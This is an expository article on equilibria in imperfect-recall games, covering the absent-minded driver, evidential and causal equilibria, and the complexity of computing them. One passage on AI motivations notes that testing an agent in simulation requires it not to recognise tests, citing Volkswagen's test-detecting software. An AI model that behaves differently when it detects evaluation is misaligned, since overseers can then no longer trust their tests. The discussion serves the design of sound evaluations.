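# Causal and evidential equilibria in games with imperfect recall, and how hard they are to compute

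## The absent-minded driver and the background in games and complexity

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if she no longer knows something she knew earlier in the game, such as her own past action. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades game theorists mostly studied players who never forget. When players forget, it becomes unclear what counts as a good choice, because the plan that looks best before the game can look wrong halfway through it. Finding a good plan also becomes a serious computational problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept, with two weaker kinds of equilibrium that come from evidential and causal decision theory, and examines how hard each kind is to find.

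### A driver who cannot count exits

Much of the debate goes back to a story in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

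If he has no coin to toss, he has only two plans, because whatever he decides to do at an exit, he will do at the first one. "Exit" gets him 0, and "Continue" takes him to the motel, for 1. He cannot get home, so in the bar he should choose to continue.

Now he reaches an exit. Since his plan takes him past both exits, he gives probability 1/2 to being at either. Turning off seems worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, while the motel is worth only 1, so he wants to drop his plan. Yet he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, and he still wants the same things. In ordinary time inconsistency, a person's tastes or information change along the way. The new reasoning is also self-defeating. A driver who turns off at exits never reaches the second one, so if he takes his change of mind into account, he must conclude that he is at the first exit, where he ought to drive on.

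Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between two respectable principles. The first is that a person should stick to a good plan unless her information or preferences change. The second is that she should maximise her expected payoff at every moment, given what she then believes.

If the driver can randomise, he does better. Let c be the probability that he continues at an exit, with a fresh draw each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability c(1 − c), and he ends at the motel with probability c². His expected payoff is

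U(c) = 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

If he decides by tossing a fair coin, his expected payoff is 1.25. The derivative of the expected payoff, 4 − 6c, is zero at c = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3.

The conflict remains, though. A driver who follows c = 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he is at an exit, it is natural for him to believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he then picks the value of c that looks best from there, assuming he will keep to it at any later exit, he picks 1/3 instead of 2/3. Several theorists replied with assumptions under which 2/3 still holds, but Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, did not accept any of these as the only correct reading. They also maintained that the puzzle is strongest in the version without a coin, because a decision maker may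 not have a randomising device.

### Trees, information sets and forgetting

The driver's problem is a very small game with one player. A game tree starts at a root and branches at each node into the available actions. Every path ends at a leaf, which fixes a payoff for each player. Some nodes may be chance nodes, which have a fixed probability for each branch. The driver's tree has two decision nodes, one for each exit, and three leaves that pay 0, 4 and 1.

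An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart when she is at one of them. All of them must have the same available actions, because otherwise she could use the differences to tell them apart. The driver's two exits are in the same information set. Throughout the game, the player knows the whole tree and is unsure only of where she is in it.

An information set can contain several nodes even when nobody forgets anything, for instance when a card player cannot see her opponent's hand. Whether a player forgets depends on her own history. At each of her nodes, this history is a record of the information sets she has reached, including the current one, and the actions she has taken. She has perfect recall if all nodes in the same information set have the same record, and imperfect recall otherwise. The driver's record is "exit in sight" at the first exit and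 "exit in sight, continued, exit in sight" at the second. He cannot tell the exits apart, so they belong to the same information set even though their records differ, and he therefore has imperfect recall.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into three requirements. A player must remember her own actions, she must keep any information she once had, and it must always be clear which of her decisions are past, which is current and which are still to come. The driver fails the third requirement because he cannot tell whether the second exit is the one in front of him or is still ahead.

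The driver is absentminded, meaning that he has the kind of imperfect recall in which one play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. The degree of absentmindedness is the greatest number of such passes, which is 2 for him. Absentmindedness can greatly reduce a player's payoff. A driver who could count exits would get 4, while this one can expect at most 4/3. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, find that the gain from perfect recall has no upper bound across games in general.

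A player can also forget without being absentminded. Suppose she chooses left or right, and some time later chooses left or right again with no memory of her earlier choice. She knows that this is the later choice, but not what she chose before. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, show that one can transform a game without absentmindedness so that the player loses information only by forgetting her own past actions, as in this example. Players who always know how many moves have gone before cannot be absentminded, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules out absentmindedness by assuming that they know this.

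### Strategies, and why one toss in advance is not allowed

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. A behavioural strategy assigns each information set a probability distribution over actions, and the player draws a new action from it at every visit. The driver's "continue with probability 2/3" is a behavioural strategy. A strategy's ex ante utility is its expected payoff computed before the game starts, which is 4/3 for the driver's strategy.

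A profile lists one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her ex ante utility by changing her whole strategy while the others keep theirs. With a single player, a Nash equilibrium is just an optimal strategy, which for the driver is c = 2/3. The evidential and causal equilibria are weaker conditions. An evidential equilibrium requires only that no player gains by changing her behaviour at one information set, and a causal equilibrium that no player gains by changing it on a single visit to that set.

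Game theorists also use mixed strategies, in which the player randomly draws a whole pure plan before the game begins and then follows it. Under imperfect recall, this is not equivalent to randomising afresh at each choice. A mixed strategy doesn't help the driver, since a lottery between "always exit" and "always continue" pays at most 1. But the player who chooses left or right twice can use a single toss in advance to go left both times or right both times, each with probability 1/2. If she drew afresh at 50/50 each time, her two choices would differ half the time. To follow the plan from the toss, however, she must still know the result at her later choice, which means she also knows what she did earlier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* sets mixed strategies aside because they would give a form of memory to a player whose lack of memory is the subject of study.

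### Why AI researchers care about forgetting

Human forgetting is erratic and hard to model as a game. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that AI agents fit the model better, since their designers sometimes have reason to make them forget and then know exactly what is forgotten. Poker is the established case. Programmers shrink a game that is too large to solve into a smaller one, called an abstraction, which drops unimportant details of the past to leave room for more detail about the present. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, such abstractions were a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em. Privacy can also be a reason to make an agent forget. A driving assistant that steps in when the human makes a serious error has to judge the driver's skill, but it may not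 be allowed to store information about the person. A team whose members share a goal but cannot communicate behaves like one forgetful player, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein found in work by Isbell from 1957 on organisations with many agents. Much the same holds for copies of one agent when one copy does not know what another has just seen. Developers may also want to test an agent in simulation before they trust it with the real task. The test works only if the agent cannot tell simulation from reality, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point out that the agent must then also forget whether it has been through a simulation before. They give Volkswagen's diesel cars as a cautionary example, since software in some of them recognised emissions tests. An agent that forgets its earlier simulations is in much the same position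 as the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell at an exit whether he has already passed one.

### Expected utility as a polynomial

The driver's utility, 4c(1 − c) + c², is a polynomial in his action probability. The same is true of every game of this kind, and the later results on computing equilibria all rely on this fact. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the players' and chance's actions on the path to it. A player's ex ante utility is the sum, over all leaves, of this probability times the player's payoff at the leaf. Since the chance probabilities are fixed, the sum is a polynomial in the players' action probabilities. Its degree is at most the number of decisions on the longest path, and a computer can write it down in time polynomial in the size of the game.

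Absentmindedness introduces powers of a probability into the utility function. The driver's formula contains c² because he meets the same information set twice on the way to the motel. On a longer road in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, with absentmindedness of degree 3, the utility is 6c²e, where e = 1 − c is the probability of exiting. If no path visits an information set twice, each term contains at most one probability from that set, so the utility is linear in the player's choice there when everything else is held fixed. A linear function of these probabilities reaches its maximum at a pure action. The player can therefore go through her information sets one by one and replace each distribution with its best single action without lowering her utility. This is Isbell's theorem that a single player without absentmindedness never needs to randomise, whereas the driver does because his utility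 is not linear in c.

The probabilities at an information set are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such distributions is a simplex, and a strategy consists of one point from each information set's simplex. Finding an optimal strategy in a one-player game therefore means maximising a polynomial over a product of simplices. A maximum always exists because the polynomial is continuous and the set of strategies is closed and bounded.

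The translation also runs the other way, from any polynomial to a game. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this in their 2026 paper with 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. The game has one information set for each variable, and at each the player can go on or stop. Her probability of going on at set x is the value of x, and likewise for y and z. The root is a chance node with one branch per term, so here two branches, each with probability 1/2. The branch for 2x²y has one decision per factor: two visits to x, then one to y. The branch for −3xyz visits x, y and z once each. Whenever the player stops, she gets 0. If she goes on to the end of a branch, she gets the coefficient of that term times the number of terms, which is 4 on one branch and −6 on the other. Her expected payoff is

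½ · 4 · x²y + ½ · (−6) · xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz,

as required. (The best she can do is 2, by always going on at x and y and always stopping at z.) The player has to be forgetful for this to work. At x she must not know whether she has been there before, and at y she must not know whether she has passed x once or twice.

The recipe works for any polynomial over a product of simplices, with one action for each variable. It also works for several players, each with her own polynomial, if the payoffs at every leaf are set by each player's own coefficient. The tree stays small because it grows only with the number of terms, their degree and the number of actions. A general method for playing games with forgetful players well would therefore also be a general method for maximising polynomials, and the two tasks are difficult for the same reasons.

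One such difficulty appears at once. The best strategy may involve numbers that no one can write down exactly. In their 2023 paper Tewolde and colleagues use the polynomial

p(x) = −(16/3)x⁶ + x² + x.

Its derivative, −32x⁵ + 2x + 1, is zero only at x ≈ 0.58365, where p has its maximum. That number is irrational and cannot be written using sums, products, quotients and roots of whole numbers. The recipe above turns p into a game with three branches whose only nonzero payoffs are −16, 3 and 3. So even a game with a very short description can have a solution that no computer can print in full. Looking for an evidential or causal equilibrium instead does not avoid the problem, because in this example both are at the same point.

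Researchers therefore mostly look for approximate solutions. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by a permitted deviation, with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1.

### The vocabulary of complexity

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the game tree, with its payoffs and chance probabilities written out in digits. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

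- A decision problem asks for a yes or a no, for instance whether some strategy earns at least a given amount. A search problem asks for the solution itself.
- P contains the decision problems that an algorithm can settle in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- NP contains the decision problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
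- Σ₂ᵖ lies one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a given condition holds?", with x and y ranging over finitely many possibilities. An algorithm for NP could solve them if it could also consult, at no cost, a solver for NP problems.
- ∃ℝ contains questions about whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. "Can the driver earn at least t?" has this form, since it asks for a c between 0 and 1 with 4c(1 − c) + c² ≥ t.
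- ∃∀ℝ allows one more layer: are there real numbers such that, for all choices of some further real numbers, the conditions hold?
- PLS contains search problems in which a solution must exist because one can keep moving to a better neighbouring candidate until no neighbour is better. Each step is quick, but there may be a great many of them.
- PPAD contains search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in a game without forgetting is the best-known example.
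- CLS contains search problems that amount to local optimisation over a continuous region. It is exactly the intersection of PLS and PPAD.
- Inverse-polynomial precision means that 1/ε may grow only polynomially with the size of the game. With inverse-exponential precision 1/ε may be exponentially larger than the tree, so a solver has to get many more digits right.

NP lies inside both Σ₂ᵖ and ∃ℝ, and ∃ℝ lies inside ∃∀ℝ. *Imperfect-Recall Games* assumes, as is commonly believed, that all the inclusions among these classes are strict, and its ranking of the equilibrium concepts depends on that assumption. If CLS equaled PLS, for example, proving one kind of equilibrium CLS-complete and another PLS-complete would not show that the first is easier to find.

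## Causal and evidential equilibria: two ways to deviate

The absent-minded driver's problem arises when he reconsiders his whole plan partway through the drive. The multiselves approach, which goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose tastes change over time, limits what a player can reconsider. It treats her as a group of agents, one for each information set, who all have her payoffs. Each agent decides only what happens at its own set and takes the behaviour at all other sets as given.

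With perfect recall this division does no harm, because a player who cannot improve at any single information set, reached or not, cannot improve at all. With imperfect recall it can do great harm. Suppose the player who chooses left or right twice, forgetting her first choice, gets 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for a mismatch. If she plans to go left both times, neither agent wants to change, since switching alone leads to 0, and she gets 1 when she could get 2. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that the 2 can be replaced by any larger number, so her possible loss is unlimited.

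Here each agent acts only once. This approach is incomplete if an absentminded player can return to the same information set, because it leaves open whether she also acts differently on her other visits if she acts differently now.

### Whether a change carries over

The two possible answers are named after two theories of rational choice, which philosophers usually compare using Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the standard version. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A powerful predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by the outcome one should expect given that one performs it,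 so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act causes. Since the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, CDT recommends taking both.

Other visits to the same information set raise the same issue as the predictor. The driver's choice at one exit does not cause his choice at the other, but it is good evidence of it, because he is the same person in what looks to him like the same situation.

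Let μ be the profile that the players follow, I an information set of some player, and α a probability distribution over the actions at I. Write μ[I→α] for the profile in which she uses α on every visit to I and nothing else changes. The profile μ is an EDT equilibrium if, for every player, every information set I of hers and every α,

U(μ) ≥ U(μ[I→α]),

where U is that player's ex ante utility.

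For CDT, suppose she takes action a at one node h of I and follows μ at all other nodes. Let U(μ | ha) be her expected payoff from the point just after that action. She does not know which node she is at, so she weights each one by the probability P(h | μ) that play reaches it:

D(a) = Σ P(h | μ) · U(μ | ha), summed over the nodes h in I.

If μ(a) is the probability that her plan gives to a, her gain from switching to α on one visit is

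G(α) = Σ (α(a) − μ(a)) · D(a), summed over the actions a.

The profile is a CDT equilibrium if G(α) ≤ 0 for every player, information set and α. Since G is linear in α, checking the pure actions is enough.

For the driver, exiting is worth D(exit) = 1 · 0 + c · 4 = 4c, because he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability c. Continuing gets him 4(1 − c) + c on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, so D(continue) = 4(1 − c) + c + c · 1 = 4 − 2c. The two values are equal at c = 2/3. If c is smaller, he prefers to continue, and if it is larger, he prefers to exit, so 2/3 is the only CDT equilibrium. It is also the only EDT equilibrium, because he has one information set and an EDT deviation lets him choose any c.

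### Why CDT equilibria are KKT points

D(a) is the partial derivative of ex ante utility with respect to the probability of a. If we add a small amount ε to that probability at every visit to I and multiply out the probability of each leaf, the terms with a single ε come from a change on exactly one visit, and the terms with ε² or higher powers come from changes on several visits. The derivative keeps only the single-visit terms, which add up to D(a).

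The CDT gain is therefore the first-order approximation of the EDT gain. If the driver moves from c to c + δ at both exits, his utility changes by

U(c + δ) − U(c) = (4 − 6c)δ − 3δ².

The CDT gain is (4 − 6c)δ. The remaining −3δ² is the joint effect of changing at both exits, which a driver who reasons causally leaves out because he considers changing at only one.

Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that with one player, the CDT equilibria are exactly the KKT points of the ex ante utility function. A KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Here, the conditions require that at each information set, all actions in use have the same partial derivative and no unused action has a higher one. They hold exactly when the player cannot gain by changing her action at a single visit. With several players, each player's strategy must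 be a KKT point of her own utility function when the others' strategies are held fixed.

### Which beliefs go with which theory

The definitions above don't involve the driver's beliefs about where he is. A driver who reasons at an exit needs such beliefs, and there are two main ways to assign them.

Under generalized thirding, the probability of being at h is P(h | μ), the probability of reaching h, divided by the expected number of visits to the information set. At c = 2/3, the driver is at the first exit with probability 3/5, as before. Exiting now gives him an expected utility of 2/5 · 4 = 8/5, and continuing gives him 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

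Generalized double halving assigns probabilities to whole routes through the game. If a route passes through the information set, its probability is its ex ante probability divided by the probability of reaching the set, however many times the route visits it. Every route in the driver's game passes an exit, so the probabilities stay the same when he arrives at one. If he also assumes that any change in his strategy applies at both exits, his expected payoff from continuing with probability c is 4c − 3c², as it was in the bar, and he again chooses c = 2/3.

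The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. A coin toss determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she never remembers an earlier waking. When she wakes, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings occurs if the coin lands heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

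Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined both rules in 1997, as "consistency" and "Z-consistency", without firmly favoring either. They also described the CDT idea as "modified multiselves", in which the driver assumes that his "twin-self" at the other exit will follow the plan whatever he does now. They proved that, under this assumption, a player never gains by deviating from an optimal strategy if beliefs follow visit frequencies, and observed that the proof does not carry over to Z-consistency. Under Z-consistency, the driver at c = 2/3 divides the probability of each route that reaches both exits equally between them, which gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to deviate from the optimal plan.

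In a 2022 working paper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer develop the general lesson that a belief rule should be judged together with a decision theory. They pair CDT with generalized thirding and EDT with generalized double halving. In either pairing, an ex ante optimal strategy remains acceptable in the middle of the game.

Piccione and Rubinstein report a hybrid described by the economist Bart Lipman, in which the driver assumes that his current decision will hold at this exit and any later one, but cannot change what he did before. If his beliefs are visit-weighted and based on a probability c of continuing, the best new probability of continuing is (4 − 3c)/6. This equals c only at c = 4/9, so he exits with probability 5/9. His expected payoff is 32/27, about 1.19, which is less than he would get by tossing a fair coin.

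The hybrid can still fit a real situation. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that a program computes the driver's strategy at each exit, and that he may replace it with one that continues with a fixed probability from then on. This gives him control over later exits but not earlier ones. If the program uses the ex ante optimum, he would prefer to install some other programs instead. The only program he never has a reason to replace is one that exits with probability 5/9.

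The table shows the driver's answer under these assumptions and under the two mismatched pairings.

| A change of mind applies to | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Ex ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| this visit only (CDT) | thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| every visit (EDT) | double halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| this and later visits (Lipman) | thirding | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| this visit only | double halving | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
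| every visit | thirding | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

In the last row the driver double-counts. Thirding already gives extra weight to routes with two exits, and he then assumes that his choice applies at both.

### Bets against Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers use such bets to argue that something is wrong with the person's beliefs or way of deciding. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the structure of Sleeping Beauty. At every waking, someone offers Beauty a bet that pays her $1.10 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. If she is a halfer and counts only the present bet, it is worth 0.55 − 0.50 = $0.05, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice, so she loses $0.45 on average. If she also takes a fair bet on the coin beforehand, in which she loses $1.55 on heads and wins $1.55 on tails,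 she is certain to lose $0.45.

The error comes from combining halving with causal reasoning. A halfer who reasons evidentially knows that accepting once means accepting every time, so she values the bet at 0.55 − 1.00 and refuses. A causal thirder values it at 1.10/3 − 2/3 and also refuses. Combining thirding with evidential reasoning leads to an error on a different bet, which costs $3 on heads and pays $1 per waking on tails. An evidential thirder values this bet at −3/3 + (2/3) · 2 = 1/3 and accepts, although it loses $0.50 on average.

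In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential reasoners still lose, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires an act to be evidence about decisions that Beauty makes with different but "symmetric" information. The definition of EDT equilibrium excludes such evidence, since a deviation changes behaviour at only one information set.

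Cooper and colleagues ask how far the causal pairing extends. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent gives probability 1/2 to being a simulation run by the predictor, even CDT favours taking one box, by 0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000 = $499,500. They extend the method to cases where other parts of the world depend on her strategy in more complicated ways, as long as the dependence is smooth enough. For some discontinuous cases, they show that no reasonable theory of self-location always makes CDT compatible with the best plan.

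### Objections to the paradox and to the model

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, call the example "provocative and worth having" but deny that it contains a paradox. They argue that at an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given, and he knows that he follows the same reasoning at both. If he wants to coordinate the two decisions, he has to do it before he sets out. Under these assumptions, which are those of CDT with thirding, the plan that was best at the bar is still best when he reaches an exit.

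In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that probabilities can change without new information. Their passenger rides in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4. At an exit, his probability is 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an exit, even though he knew he would reach an exit. They explain that the ticket is good value at the second exit and poor value at the first, and that being at the start is like knowing he is at the first. Buying at every exit earns him $5 on average, and he can work this out before he leaves, so he should plan to buy at the exits and then follow that plan.

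These critics said that a driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control what he does at a later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein replied by asking what process convinces the driver that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances. Their question expresses the evidential intuition, and the disagreement is hard to settle by mathematics alone.

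Another reply attributes the paradox to the driver's beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that it depends on thirding and disappears for halfers, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein had thought that it survived under either rule. It does survive under halving if the driver treats earlier exits as beyond his control. If he then assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, the best c from his current exit onward is 5/12. Halving gives c = 2/3 only if he also treats his present choice as evidence of what he did earlier.

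Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) rejects the model itself. As Piccione and Rubinstein present his position, an information set should never contain two decisions on the same path, and the driver's problem should instead be a game between two agents, each equally likely to act first and neither in control of the other. In the only symmetric equilibrium of this game, each agent exits with probability 1/3, which is also the driver's best plan. The game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues acts first and they get home, so the expected payoff is 2, which no strategy achieves in the original problem. Piccione and Rubinstein also complained that the two-agent model removes the puzzle by definition, since it rules out that the driver controls a later exit.

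### How the equilibria are related

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy, and changing behaviour at one information set is one way of switching.

Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. Suppose a strategy is not a CDT equilibrium, so that some α has a positive CDT gain G(α) at an information set. If the player moves a small fraction t of the way from her current distribution towards α on every visit to that set, her utility changes by t · G(α) plus terms of order t² and higher. For small enough t the first term dominates, so this EDT deviation raises her utility and the strategy is not an EDT equilibrium either.

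Neither statement holds in reverse. For example, in the game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, going left twice is an EDT equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the player cannot gain by changing strategy at a single information set but can gain by changing it at both.

The longer road with utility 6c²e, where home is at the third exit and worth 6 and everything else pays 0, is an example of the other gap. If the driver plans always to exit, he only ever reaches the first exit. Continuing there once would take him to the second exit, where he would leave and still get 0. No single-visit change helps, so the plan is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because tossing a fair coin at every exit would give him 6 · ¼ · ½ = 0.75. The plan is therefore a KKT point even though no strategy pays less. Checking only pure EDT deviations would miss the improvement, because always continuing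 also pays 0.

CDT and EDT equilibria coincide without absentmindedness, because utility is then linear in the player's choice at each information set and the first-order approximation is exact. EDT equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria if each player has only one information set, because an EDT deviation can then change a player's whole strategy.

A single-player game always has an optimal strategy, so the hierarchy guarantees that both weaker equilibria exist there too. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the modified multiselves approach to several players and proves that the resulting equilibria always exist, whereas EDT equilibria may not.

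### Gains measured before or during the game

The definitions above measure every gain in ex ante utility. Piccione and Rubinstein used de se utility, the payoff the player expects in the middle of the game, given her beliefs about where she is. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that D(a) equals the expected number of visits to the information set times the de se value of action a under CDT with thirding. Both measures give the same exact equilibria, because multiplying by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain.

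For approximate equilibria, it matters whether we measure the gain from a deviation at the node or before the game. Suppose a player with perfect recall reaches a node with probability 0.001 and plans an action there whose payoff is 1 lower than that of the best action. She would gain 1 by switching once she is at the node, but her expected gain before the game is only 0.001, so an ex ante approximate equilibrium may still include the mistake.

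*Imperfect-Recall Games* nevertheless adopts the ex ante measure. De se utility may suit people, who care about how things go from now on, but the paper argues that an AI agent or a team should judge its choices by their effect on the whole game. De se utility is also undefined at an information set the player never reaches, because it requires beliefs about an event of probability zero and the formula divides by zero. When the player reaches the set only rarely, the denominator is tiny, and small errors in ex ante utility can become large errors in de se utility. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues had to restrict part of their analysis to games with a known lower bound on the positive visit frequencies, which many simple games lack. Ex ante utility avoids the problem because choices at an unreached set have no effect on it. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*,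 also take an ex ante view, but they require the strategy that players commit to before the game to remain optimal even off the path of play.

The ex ante measure can also produce utilities larger than any payoff in the game. Suppose a road has n exits, each exit pays 1, and the player gets 0 if she never turns off. If she plans always to continue, she passes all n exits. The CDT formula adds up what she would gain by turning off at each one, which gives n. The de se formula divides this sum by the n visits and gives the sensible answer, 1. The CDT utility is still never larger than twice the number of nodes in the tree times the largest payoff in absolute value.

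## Finding an equilibrium with one player

With one player all three solutions exist, so what matters is how much computation it takes to find one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the following comparison, where ε is the permitted error:

| Task | Inverse-exponential ε | Inverse-polynomial ε |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some strategy reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the actions per information set | PLS-complete | in P |
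| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | in P |

### Optimal play

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan proved in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) that deciding exactly whether the player can earn at least t is ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even if the degree of absentmindedness is only 4.

In the approximate version, an algorithm must answer yes if some strategy achieves a utility of at least t and no if every strategy achieves at most t − ε. If the best achievable utility is between these values, either answer is acceptable. This version is in NP because rounding a strategy's probabilities changes its utility only slightly, so the rounded strategy can serve as a short proof of a "yes".

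The approximate version is also NP-hard, which follows from work by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo from 1992. A game built from a list of logical clauses, such as "x or not-y or z", shows why. Chance picks a clause, and the player assigns truth values to its three variables, one after another. Each time she sees only the variable's name, and she remembers neither the clause nor her earlier answers. She gets 1 if her answers make the clause true and 0 otherwise. Since she has one information set per variable, a pure strategy is an assignment of truth values, and its payoff is the share of clauses it satisfies. She can earn 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

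Johan Håstad showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. The approximate problem therefore stays hard for any constant ε below 1/8.

This game has many information sets and a chance move, but neither is necessary for hardness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a hard game with a single information set, which the player visits twice. On each visit, she names one of n variables and gives it a truth value. If she names the same variable twice, she receives a large penalty B. Otherwise, she gets the number of clauses that her two answers satisfy. Each clause now has the form "x and not-y".

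She cannot remember which variable she named first, so she has to randomise. If she names variable i with probability pᵢ, she repeats herself with probability Σpᵢ², which is smallest when every pᵢ is 1/n. The penalty is large enough to keep her close to this. Dividing a variable's share between "true" and "false" never helps, because her utility is linear in that division. Her best strategy thus corresponds to one assignment, and if it satisfies s clauses, her payoff is

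−B/n + 2s/n²,

because each satisfied clause can come up in two orders, each with probability 1/n². To play well, she has to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, which is again NP-hard. Inverse-polynomial precision is enough for this result, and the degree of absentmindedness is only 2.

### EDT equilibria: information sets take turns

In an EDT equilibrium, the behaviour at each information set only has to be optimal given the behaviour at all the others. An approximate equilibrium can therefore be found by starting with any strategy and repeatedly replacing the distribution at one information set with the best one given the rest, until no replacement would raise the player's ex ante utility by much. Each replacement raises this utility, so the process never returns to an earlier strategy. The problem belongs to PLS because this method is a local search.

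The difficult step is finding the best distribution at one information set, because under absentmindedness utility may be a high-degree polynomial in the probabilities there. The algorithm in *Imperfect-Recall Games* first finds the highest utility achievable at that set by binary search, then narrows down the probabilities by repeatedly halving their ranges. Each step solves an ∃ℝ question whose only variables are these probabilities. Known algorithms solve such questions in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed, which is why the number of actions must be limited.

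At each information set, the algorithm finds a distribution over actions whose payoff is within ε/2 of the best, and switches to it only if the gain is at least ε/2. When no such switch remains, the player cannot gain more than ε by changing the distribution at any one information set. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the algorithm makes at most 2/ε switches. The number of switches is therefore polynomial when ε is inverse-polynomial, but may be exponential when ε is inverse-exponential.

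Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that, without the limit on actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an EDT equilibrium even to inverse-polynomial precision unless NP = ZPP, which most researchers doubt. ZPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without error in polynomial expected time. The result holds even with a single information set, where an EDT equilibrium has to be an optimal strategy.

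The 2023 paper left open how hard the problem is when the number of actions is limited. *Imperfect-Recall Games* settles this with a reduction from the problem of finding a locally maximal cut in a weighted graph, which Schäffer and Yannakakis proved PLS-complete in 1991. A cut divides the graph's vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between them. It is locally maximal if moving any single vertex to the other group would not increase its weight.

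In the corresponding game, each vertex v has an information set with two actions, one for each group. Let xᵥ be the probability of choosing the first group, w(u,v) the weight of the edge between u and v, and W the total weight of all edges. The player's utility is

2(W + 1) · Σ(½ − xᵥ)² + Σ w(u,v) · [xᵤ(1 − xᵥ) + (1 − xᵤ)xᵥ],

where the first sum runs over vertices and the second over edges. The second sum is the expected weight of the cut if each vertex picks its group independently. The first sum rewards the player for making definite choices.

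For a graph with just one edge, of weight 1, the formula becomes

p = 4[(½ − x)² + (½ − y)²] + x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y.

At (0, 0), both vertices are in the same group and p = 2. If y stays at 0, then p = 4x² − 3x + 2. Its slope at x = 0 is −3, so a small increase in x lowers utility. The same holds for y, so (0, 0) is a CDT equilibrium. But as x increases from 0 to 1, utility falls to about 1.44 and then rises to 3. An EDT deviation can move x directly from 0 to 1, so (0, 0) is not an EDT equilibrium.

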